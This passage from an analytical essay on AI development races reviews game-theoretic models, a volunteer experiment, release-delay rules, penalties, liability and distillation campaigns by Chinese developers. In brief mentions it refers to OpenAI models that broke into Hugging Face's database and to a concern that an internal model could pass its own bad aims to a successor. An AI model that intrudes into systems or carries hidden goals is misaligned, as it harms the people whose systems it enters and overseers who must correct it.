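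In what Han and colleagues call the early regime, the finish is near and the prize dwarfs the income along the way. The results then depend only on s and p. Take the prize divided by the number of steps, B/W, as the unit of payoff. Two safe developers finish together and get ½ each. Two unsafe ones also tie, but they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so each can expect (1 − p)s/2. Mutual safety is better for both when

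½ > (1 − p)s/2, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safe conduct spreads is a separate matter. When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, it takes the whole prize and can expect (1 − p)s, while the safe developer gets nothing. To find which habit is more likely to take over a population, Han and colleagues add up what each earns against both kinds of opponent. The safe habit earns ½ + 0. The unsafe habit earns (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or 3(1 − p)s/2. Safe conduct has the advantage only when

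½ > 3(1 − p)s/2, that is, when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If p lies between the two thresholds, developers would do better if all of them were safe, but unsafe conduct still spreads. If an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one (s = 1.5), the thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. At p = 0.6, near the middle of that range, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Against a safe opponent | Against an unsafe opponent |
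|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whether its opponent is safe or unsafe. But when both are unsafe, each earns 0.30, whereas each would earn 0.50 if both were safe. A rule that made both safe would leave both better off.

Such a rule is unnecessary above the band. At p = 0.9, disaster is so likely that safe conduct spreads without it, though encouragement might speed this up while developers are still unsure what works. Below the band, the rule is harmful. At p = 0.2, two unsafe developers have an expected payoff of 0.60 each, and forcing them both to be safe would reduce that payoff by a sixth.

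"Harmful" here means harmful to welfare, which the model measures as the developers' average payoff. In the basic version, only the unsafe developer suffers the disaster, and Han and colleagues report that the early-regime thresholds do not change when the developers in the race share the damage. Neither version counts people outside the race. If a disaster also hurt the public, a safety rule would be worth having at lower values of p. The model also penalizes caution rather heavily, because a safe developer gets none of the prize even when its unsafe rival fails.

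With more than two developers, the band widens upwards until no region remains in which safe conduct spreads by itself, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts corners and wins. Unequal competition can have the opposite effect. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulate industries in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with few. They find that unsafe conduct is much rarer in these networks and suggest that regulators could concentrate on the well-connected minority. However, their simulated populations have at least 100 members, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models and nearly all of them compete directly.

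*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares fines for all unsafe conduct with fines only for developers that have broken a voluntary safety commitment. Both reduce unsafe conduct inside the band, but only fines for all unsafe conduct also suppress useful risk-taking below it.

In the late regime, the finish is so distant that income along the way matters more than the prize. Developers then usually act safely, and the extent to which others detect unsafe conduct has more influence than speed. Developers' conduct still diverges from their interests in a band of fairly low risk, where they are too cautious. A safety rule suited to a short race could therefore lower welfare in a long one. Regulators would need to know which kind of race they were in, but forecasts of AI progress disagree too much to settle this.

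### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume people respond to incentives in certain ways. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this assumption with paid online volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half.

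When both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money for the round, and when both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. When the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end received a prize of 100 units, which the players split if they tied. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was proportional to the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

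The expected payoff from choosing Unsafe depended heavily on these maximums. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each at the 10% maximum, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that participants would be more cautious at 90% risk than at 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, also did not predict Unsafe choices. After seeing the first results, the researchers added a 10% group, which differed modestly from the other two. Their estimates suggest more Unsafe play at the lowest risk, although one of their captions gives the opposite direction.

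They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, and the clearest was imitation. For a participant who had just played Safe and was at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This fits the conditional habit in the evolutionary models. But the link was weaker and only borderline significant (p = 0.057) in the type of regression they had originally planned, which allows for differences between pairs. Some of the apparent imitation may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

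The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the participant's first choice. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, with those who were ahead taking more risks. The data suggest that a cautious player may abandon caution after falling behind, but they don't show that falling behind drives unsafe development in general.

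Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their races were short and simple, that the risk fell only on the player who took it, and that they found these patterns through exploratory analysis. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. It also has little bearing on secrecy, because participants could see their opponent's progress, earnings and accumulated risk throughout. To learn how companies respond when a competitor withholds a model, researchers have to study the companies' own conduct.

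### Release is not a separate move

In most of these models, a developer wins by finishing first and makes no decision about release. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the winner's AI succeeds or causes a disaster as soon as it exists. The winning state in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model uses its technology automatically. Developers in Han and colleagues' model earn income at every step but never decide whether to sell anything. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe instead treat deployment as a choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), and examine when states would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

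If a model has no separate decision about release, the effect of a release restriction depends on what the finish line represents. If it represents an ability that a developer can use privately, such as automating its own research, winning depends on the private lead, and a ban on release does not change who gets there first. The ban could still affect the race by changing what rivals know. It could also reduce the developer's income, but in the early regime of Han and colleagues this would not change conduct, since neither threshold contains b. A model in which income paid for faster research might give a different result.

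The finish line could instead be the first sale of a new kind of product. A restriction then delays the leader's sale while its rivals keep developing, and the public gap narrows. A rival that had given up might now decide that it could make the first sale by cutting its safety work. A model can represent that decision only if it makes the release date a move in the game, as work on mandatory delays does.

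## Mandatory delays, minimum standards and penalties for shipping

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) analyzes a game in which two firms develop AI models and choose only when to release them. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi labels it preliminary and incomplete. Its boldest claim, that mandatory delays lead firms to release worse models, does not follow from its equations. The game is still useful for comparing delays with other rules.

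### A game of release dates

Both firms start work at time 0, and each releases one model. A model's quality q rises with time t, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the simplest version, a firm that releases at time t earns

exp(−rt) × q(t) × s

where s is the firm's market share and r is the discount rate, which makes later income worth less. The first firm to release gets a share α, which is more than half, and the second gets 1 − α. Firms that release at the same moment split the market equally.

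Qi's example uses a quality of 1 − exp(−t), which starts at 0 and approaches 1. Suppose that r = 0.25 and α = 0.6. A monopolist waits until quality growth slows to 25% per unit of time, because after that it loses more from delayed income than it gains from a better model. This happens at t = ln 5, or about 1.61, when quality is 0.80.

A firm with a rival cannot safely wait that long, because the rival could release a moment earlier and take 60% of the market. The firm has two options. It can release first, or it can let the rival go first and then take its time, since nobody can pre-empt it any more. In the second case it releases at 1.61, like the monopolist, but gets only 40% of the market. The earliest release comes when the two options pay the same:

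exp(−0.25t) × (1 − exp(−t)) × 0.6 = exp(−0.25 × 1.61) × 0.80 × 0.4 ≈ 0.214

The solution is t ≈ 0.52, when quality is 0.41. At that date a firm switches from preferring to release second to preferring to release first. Competition therefore brings the first release forward by about two thirds and halves the model's quality.

A larger first-mover share makes the rush worse. At α = 0.7, the first release comes at 0.28. Adding competitors has the same effect, because Qi assumes that the later firms split the rest of the market. With three firms and α = 0.6, each follower gets 20% of the market, and the first release comes at about 0.21. Qi concludes that antitrust policy and safety policy can conflict.

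The paper is inconsistent about what the second firm does. In one proposition, both firms release at the earliest date, but in the worked example the second firm waits. The example is right. If both released at 0.52, each would get half the market and earn about 0.18, but the second firm could earn 0.214 by waiting until 1.61. This undermines Qi's prediction that competing releases should come in clusters, for which Qi cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within about two weeks. The worked example instead implies that one firm will release a poor model early and the other will release a much better one much later.

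The game also leaves out things that matter to real developers. The second firm gets only 40% of the market even though its model is twice as good as the first firm's, and neither firm can improve a model after releasing it.

### Whether a compulsory wait backfires

Qi then adds a mandatory delay, in which a firm announces that its model is ready, stops developing it and waits for a fixed period before releasing it. Qi concludes that firms announce earlier by the length of the wait. With a delay of 0.25, the announcement would move from 0.52 to 0.27, when quality is only 0.24, and the public would get a worse model on the same day as before.

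The payoffs in Qi's appendix give a different answer. A firm that announces at time a, with a delay of Δ, earns

exp(−r(a + Δ)) × q(a) × s

which is the original payoff multiplied by exp(−rΔ). The wait shrinks the reward for going first and the reward for going second by the same factor, about 6% here, so the date at which they are equal does not change. Both firms face the same wait, and neither gains by announcing sooner. The first announcement stays at 0.52 with a quality of 0.41, and the release moves to 0.77. Qi's appendix arrives at this same condition and then subtracts the delay anyway.

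Suppose that firms can keep training during the wait. Their earnings then depend only on the release date, as they did without the rule. The first firm announces at 0.27, trains through the waiting period and releases at 0.52 with a quality of 0.41, so the delay changes only the date of the announcement. Qi says that a delay without a freeze would move the release to 0.77 and raise quality, which would reach 0.54 in this example. That is true only if firms cannot announce early, for instance because the regulator refuses to start the waiting period until a model is finished enough to test. A wait longer than 0.52 would also postpone the release, because no firm can announce before it starts work.

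| Effect of a delay of 0.25 on the first release | Announcement | Release | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | none needed | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Training stops: Qi's stated result | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Training stops: result from Qi's payoffs | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Training continues: Qi's stated result | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Training continues: result from Qi's payoffs | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

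Delays could still lower quality for reasons outside the game. For example, a firm that had promised customers a launch date would have to submit its model earlier to keep the promise. If a delay applied to only one of the two firms, that firm would not find it worthwhile to race for any release before 0.77, so its competitor could train until at least just before then and still be first. The first model released would be better, but the regulated firm would lose the lead.

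Qi compares the freeze with drug regulation, in which a company cannot reformulate a drug while the regulator reviews it. The comparison fits the submitted version of an AI model but not the company, which can copy the weights and train the copy while officials test the original. Even the submitted version may change, as Fable 5 did when Anthropic gave it a stricter filter. If a review found a fault, it would be of little use unless it allowed such repairs.

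The game also assumes that higher quality means less harm. This is reasonable when the danger comes from a model's mistakes, such as bad medical advice. It is wrong when the danger comes from what the model does well, such as finding flaws in other people's software. Qi's example sets harm at (1 − q)², and counts a society's net benefit from each firm's model as q/2 minus that harm. Replacing the harm with q², so that it rises with capability, reverses the ranking of an early and a late release:

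| | Net benefit if quality reduces harm | Net benefit if capability raises harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early release, quality 0.41 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Late release, quality 0.80 | +0.36 | −0.24 |

In the right-hand column, any rule that keeps firms training for longer before release makes matters worse, and a freeze at submission helps. Real models fall between the two columns because capability and safeguards can vary separately, as they do in Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The game can't represent this with a single scale of quality, so it can't be used to determine whether time in review makes a frontier model safer.

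### Standards, taxes and promises compared with delays

A minimum standard forbids release until a model reaches a set quality, however long that takes. With Qi's original harm function, the best outcome for society in the worked example is a release at about time 2.00, when quality is 0.87. A monopolist would release earlier because it ignores harm to others. If the law requires a quality of 0.87, neither firm can gain by cutting development short, and both release as soon as they reach the standard because they would have preferred an earlier date.

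Qi considers a tax, charged at release and equal to the harm, that firms pay in proportion to their market share. Firms then lose money by releasing a very poor model, so they wait longer, but they still release too early because they gain by going first. Using different values (α = 0.7 and r = 0.1), Qi calculates that the tax would move the first release from 0.38 to 0.78, while the best date is 2.64. This would close 54% of the welfare gap between no rule and the best rule.

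The values used earlier allow a direct comparison of the rules:

| Rule | First release | Quality | Second release | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.41 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Delay of 0.25, training stops | 0.77 | 0.41 | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| Delay of 0.25, training continues | 0.52 | 0.41 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.86 | 0.84 |
| Minimum quality of 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.87 |

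The minimum standard easily does best here, but mostly because the regulator in the game can measure quality and knows what minimum to set. Regulators of frontier AI have neither advantage. Qi points out that European bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for writing the EU AI Act's technical standards, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay. Firms may also release first in places without the standard.

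The effect of a minimum standard also depends on what it measures. If more capable models cause more harm, a required quality of 0.87 would force developers to make a model more dangerous before selling it. A standard for safeguards, such as requiring a model's filters to stop a given share of known attacks, avoids this problem. Developers would then compete to pass the test sooner, which is good if the test measures safety but much less so if they learn to pass it without making their models safer.

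To set a tax, regulators need to know how much harm to expect. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that an ordinary tax on harm falls short because regulators cannot observe what developers believe about the risks, according to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026). They propose a rule with two stages, limited experiments and then public release. Under Executive Order 14409, trusted partners also get access to a model before the public does, but the order sets no test that the model must pass before public release.

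Qi also considers promises not to release before a certain date. If others can detect and punish a breach, two firms can both wait until about the monopolist's release date of 1.61. Otherwise, each firm ignores the promises and releases as early as it would without them. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause if safety measures lagged behind capabilities. This fits the prediction, but it is only one example.

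In a staged release, a firm first offers its model to a small group and learns something about the risks. Its income and the possible harm are both proportional to the size of that group. If the first mover takes a large share of the market, each restricted stage costs more, so competing firms use fewer and shorter stages. This suggests that a government could make staging more attractive by requiring it of every competitor at once.

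### The two parts of the prize

A penalty for shipping is a fine, tax or liability that a developer owes because it released a model or because the released model did harm. The developer's decision depends on the expected penalty, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For example, a fine of 8 with a 50% chance of enforcement gives an expected penalty of 4.

The firms in Qi's analysis earn nothing from a model until they release it. An AI developer can also use a model internally, above all to build the next one. The prize for developing a model therefore includes its internal research value as well as its market value, and only the market value depends on release. Suppose the market value is 10 and the internal value is 6. An expected penalty of 4 reduces the prize from 16 to 12. An expected penalty of 12 exceeds the market value, so the developer keeps the model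 private, pays no penalty and still gets the internal value of 6.

In a simple model of how this affects racing, two developers compete for the prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. In equilibrium, each spends a quarter of the prize's value.

| Expected penalty for release | Does the winner release? | Prize | Spending by each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
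| 0 | Yes | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | Yes | 12 | 3 |
| 12 | No | 6 | 1.5 |

Penalties for shipping reduce the incentive to race in this example, by more than half in the last row. Penalties above 10 have no further effect, because a developer can avoid them by not shipping. A penalty of 100 leaves the same prize of 6 as a penalty of 10.

The internal value could fall below 6, because part of it comes from the hope of selling a successor, and that part shrinks if the successor would face the same penalty. It could also rise. Choi and colleagues cite Korinek and Vipra's argument that a company with better internal models makes faster progress on its next version, which may let the leader keep extending its lead. If AI did much more of the research and the internal value rose to 20, a prohibitive penalty would reduce the prize from 30 to 20, a cut of only a third.

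The two penalties in the table also affect secrecy differently. With an expected penalty of 4, the winner still launches its model, so everyone can see what it has built. With a penalty of 12, the developers compete for the internal value, and outsiders learn the result only if the winner tells them. The older race models differ on whether such ignorance makes competitors more careful, so it should not be counted as a pure loss. But customers and independent researchers lose access to the model whether or not competitors become more careful.

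The same penalty can affect companies differently. At an expected penalty of 4, a developer with a market value of 10 releases its model, but one with a market value of 3 and an internal value of 6 keeps its model private. A flat penalty therefore drives companies with few customers out of the market first, whether or not their models are dangerous.

A penalty that depends on harm is better in this respect, since a developer can reduce it by making the model safer. Suppose the developer with a market value of 10 and an expected liability of 12 can spend 2 on safeguards that reduce the expected liability to 3. It then earns 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 by releasing the safer model. The same safeguards would be a waste of money under a flat charge of 12, because they would not reduce the charge.

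All this assumes that somebody enforces the penalty. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, examine that assumption with an evolutionary game between users, developers and regulators. Following the rules costs a developer c. Breaking them risks a fine u, but only if a user adopts the product and the regulator does its job. If a fraction x of users adopt and a fraction z of regulators enforce, compliance pays when

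u × x × z > c

With a fine of 10, adoption by 60% of users and enforcement by half the regulators, the expected fine is only 3. In the basic version of the game, regulators bear the costs of enforcement and gain nothing from it, so they stop enforcing however large the fine is. Alalawi and colleagues find that it can help to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers and to let users see which regulators do their work. Under their formula, the expected fine is zero for a model that no outside user adopts, which is the weakness of any penalty for shipping.

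### What the present laws penalise

Under the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, developers of advanced models can be fined for breaching their duties under these laws, but not merely for releasing a model. Only some of those duties arise at release.

The European fines are by far the largest. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. *Beware delaying public deployment* says the conditions for putting the most powerful models on the EU market include notification, evaluations, risk reduction and some cybersecurity. A fine for selling a model without meeting these conditions would be close to a penalty for shipping. The Commission can also fine a provider for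 giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model for an evaluation.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). An earlier version of the bill set a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

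The RAISE Act takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature lowered these amounts from $10 million and $30 million when it amended the act in March 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

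Both state laws apply these penalties to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, for the same four kinds of breach: failing to publish or submit a required document, making false statements about risk, failing to report a serious incident, and failing to follow the developer's own published safety framework. The first kind includes the only duty that depends directly on release, which is to publish a report on a new model, with its risk assessments, before or when the developer deploys it. The developer can publish the report and release the model on the same day, so neither law imposes a waiting period, though preparing the assessments takes time.

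Beyond its release rules, much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to internal conduct. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and their safety frameworks must cover internal use. The maximum fine for a missing summary is the same as for a missing release report. The act also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a statement about their ownership and contacts. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day.

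| Law | Maximum fine | Breaches that arise at release | Other breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Selling a general-purpose model in the EU without meeting the act's duties | Misleading the Commission or refusing it access for an evaluation |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Releasing a model without the required report | False statements, unreported incidents, missing internal-use summaries, breach of own framework |
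| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Releasing a model without the required report | The same as in SB 53; a separate penalty for not filing the ownership statement |

A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. In the earlier example, it would take almost nothing off the market value of 10, so it is very unlikely to stop a major launch. The state laws probably work more through publicity and the trouble of a lawsuit than through fines. The maximum European fine is large enough to influence a launch in Europe, if the Commission imposes it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which threatened criminal charges, is the strongest penalty for shipping so far, and it did not rely on either kind of law.

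### Liability for harm

Liability makes a developer compensate the people its model harms. Unlike the penalties in the state laws, it has no fixed maximum, and it can exceed a model's market value. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it doesn't affect any rights they have under other laws.

Choi and colleagues examine how liability would affect when firms release a technology. In their game, each of two firms has a technology that may be unsafe and can release it now or test it privately and decide later. An early release shows everyone whether that technology is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is unsafe. The two technologies are similar, so each firm also learns something from its rival's release. The firm that releases first gets the larger market share.

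In this game, competition can make firms rush to win the larger share, or wait too long so that the rival takes the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. The following thresholds assume that liability equals the profit from a safe technology and that both periods count equally, and they exclude cases where firms rush only because they expect their rival to. If a technology has a 60% chance of being unsafe, rushing can occur only when the first mover's share is above 75%. When the share is smaller, the problem is too little early release. If the chance is above about 73%, neither firm releases early, and competition makes no difference.

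Liability can correct a firm's view of the harm, but the right amount is less than the full damage. Customers share the benefits of the firm's technology, so a firm that had to pay for all the harm would be too cautious. Choi and colleagues show that the ratio of the harm the firm doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for should equal the ratio of customers' gain to the firm's profit. If customers gain half as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for two thirds of the damage.

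Even the right amount of liability does not stop firms from rushing to release. The two firms then want the release date that is best for them jointly, but each can still profit by releasing slightly before the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the first mover's advantage, for example by supporting open-weight models, and regulating release directly where that is not enough. Their result agrees with Qi's on taxes in that making a firm pay for harm does not remove its reason to be first.

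Liability can also fall on someone other than the developer. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that gets early access to an AI model and uses it to repair its software before attackers can use the same model. The bank's liability for a breach determines how hard it works on repairs during this period. More liability is not always better, because attackers who expect the repairs rush to attack before the bank finishes. A longer period of early access justifies higher liability, since the bank can repair more before attackers get the model. Project Glasswing gave its partners a similar head start, so the project's value depends partly on whether they had enough reason to use the early access.

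*Beware delaying public deployment* objects that liability for developers might delay public release without affecting internal use, which "doesn't cause direct harm". This corresponds to the expected penalty of 12 in the example above, where the developer gives up the market but keeps the research value. The author raises this as a worry and is far from confident that such policies do more harm than good.

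The objection is right about the incentive but too sweeping about the harm. OpenAI had not yet released the models that broke into Hugging Face's database. A liability rule would give a developer reason to contain such models better if it covered all harm from a model, released or not, but not if it covered only harm from products. Neither kind of rule could easily address the essay's main concern, that an internal model could pass its own bad aims to a more capable successor. The damage might appear years later in a different model, when a court might be unable to trace it or the developer unable to pay for it.

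## Whether holding back releases slows rivals

A delay or a fine changes one developer's decision about when to release a model. Its effect on competitors depends on what they would have gained from the release. The argument that holding back a model slows competitors has three premises: they make progress partly by using what other developers release, a restriction takes some of that away, and they cannot replace what they lose through their own work or with someone else's models.

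One company's release could affect another's progress through money, copying, research tools or a sense of urgency. Most of the published evidence is about Chinese developers, and the US restrictions do not cover their own releases.

### Money

A developer that cannot sell a model has less money for the next one, so a restriction first slows that developer. Its competitors lose nothing, and they gain if they pick up its customers. Lost income can slow the whole field only if the restriction covers most of the leading developers.

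The June 2026 restrictions probably cost developers little revenue. Fable 5 was off sale for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late. Even if Fable 5 had been Anthropic's only product, 19 days would be about 5% of a year's sales, and the company kept selling its other models. This estimate excludes later sales lost from customers who left for good. Holding back Mythos Preview may have cost Anthropic more, since the company kept it off general sale for months, but ordinary customers could buy a similar model, Fable 5, after about two months.

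Sales also provide only part of a developer's funds. AI companies were still unprofitable in April 2026, mainly because of their research costs, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. Investors who believe a withheld model is good may pay for its successor anyway.

Chinese developers depend even less on sales. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, partly because most of them give their best models away. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in a joint report (2026) that the leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A few extra customers would therefore not change their research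 budgets much. The ChinaTalk newsletter's essay *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also questions whether income lost by US developers would go to Chinese ones.

### Copying

Distillation requires access to a competitor's model but not to its weights, since the copier trains on the model's answers to a very large number of prompts. Accusations of large-scale copying go back to early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's API to extract reasoning that the models normally hide from users. In February 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence of systematic copying campaigns by Chinese companies, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Anthropic has given the following figures for its Claude models.

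| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | About 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million |

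The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic gave the first Alibaba figure to US senators in June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026) and published the last two figures in September (Exame, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*, 2026). The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

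Anthropic linked the accounts to companies through network addresses and data about the requests, evidence that outsiders cannot check. It also uses these findings to argue for export controls on AI chips. However, its competitors reported similar campaigns, and in September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies they accused of running such campaigns since 2024.

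MiniMax's behaviour suggests that new releases matter to companies that copy other companies' models. It was still collecting answers from an earlier Claude model when Anthropic released a new one, and within 24 hours it had redirected nearly half its requests to the new model, evidently expecting to learn more from it.

Estimates of how much distillation contributes differ widely. ChinaTalk cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, based on leading US developers having about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The past relationship between computing power and capability suggests this should put the US developers about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months, to 6.5 months. The observed lead averages about seven months.

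The close match is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk lists other ways Chinese developers benefit from following US ones: buying training data and practice tasks months later at a fraction of the price, adopting methods that others have already proven, and stealing secrets. If these also shorten the lag, either distillation contributes less than 6.5 months or the original lead should have been longer than 13 months.

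Epoch AI reaches a similar but vaguer conclusion. It guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but probably cannot remove it. Part of its evidence comes from smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A company therefore still needs a large model of its own to make good use of a competitor's answers.

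In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert examines the February figures and considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), most of them by MiniMax. By comparison, the open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for a similar stage of training. Lambert thinks this much data could noticeably improve a model, but doesn't consider it crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training. Researchers have often found that training a model on another model's answers makes it worse.

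Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, arguing that Chinese developers would manage without US models. Training on copied answers mostly gives a model a good start. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, where the model must learn from its own attempts at problems whose solutions a program can check. DeepSeek showed early on that it could train a reasoning model without first training it on copied answers. Chinese companies could also pay their own experts to write examples, as US developers do.

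These points make it very unlikely that a cut-off would stop Chinese progress, but they are less convincing as evidence that it would not slow that progress. Beren, whose own company also distils, says that developers prefer copying because hiring experts is far more expensive and slower, and that training a model without first copying from another is less efficient. A company with little computing power would face both problems.

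### What a delay does to a copier

Suppose a US developer releases its models immediately and a Chinese competitor is seven months behind. If the US developer then starts holding every model back for six months, the result depends on how much the competitor was learning from the new releases.

| | Months behind the leader's best internal model | Months behind its best public model |
|---|---|---|
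| Before the delay | 7 | 7 |
| After, if the competitor only follows public models | 13 | 7 |
| After, if the competitor doesn't need them | 7 | 1 |

ChinaTalk expects roughly the middle row, because it thinks following US developers saves Chinese developers at least six months. It also estimates that a Chinese developer learning nothing from the United States would be 13 or 14 months behind. On that view, delays much longer than six months would hardly slow the competitor any further and would only narrow the gap between its models and publicly released US ones.

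The June 2026 restrictions were far too short to slow rivals, since even a company that relied completely on new US releases would have lost less than three weeks. Older models also remained available. Alibaba's first campaign ended four days before Fable 5 went on sale, so it drew on earlier Claude models. Anthropic still told US lawmakers that the campaign could help Chinese developers approach the abilities of Mythos, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba*.

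A developer can also make copying harder while keeping its model on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have reduced the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

Even a reduction of that size may leave a rival enough data to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Losing 90% of those tokens would still leave MiniMax 10 billion, though copying Claude's programming skills may take more than copying R1's reasoning. Developers also can't easily hide a model's programming work, because the customer's own computer usually runs the model's commands. The customer can therefore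 record each step and train on the ones that worked.

### Research tools

A competitor's engineers can also benefit from a public model without training on its answers. They can use it to write code, plan experiments or grade another model's work. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude for research on reinforcement learning and model architecture, and that DeepSeek used it to grade answers. American companies do this too. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had been using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, before GPT-5 launched.

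Developers' terms of service have long forbidden customers from using a model to build competing ones. According to Lambert, nobody has taken action against smaller companies for breaking this rule. Anthropic has also begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. This is hard to enforce because code for training an AI model looks much like other code, and a competitor can open accounts under false names.

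*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that faster research by competitors is plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public release, though probably not big enough to outweigh the benefits. The size of the effect depends on what other tools a competitor has. OpenAI has its own programming system, Codex, so without Claude it loses only the difference between the two, while a company with weaker tools loses more. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that leading companies' research gains from their own models were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to grow over the next few years. If they do, access to other companies' models will also matter more.

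A restricted release may not exclude competitors. Google, which builds its own frontier models, was one of the first partners in Project Glasswing, so its engineers could see Mythos Preview's capabilities.

### Urgency

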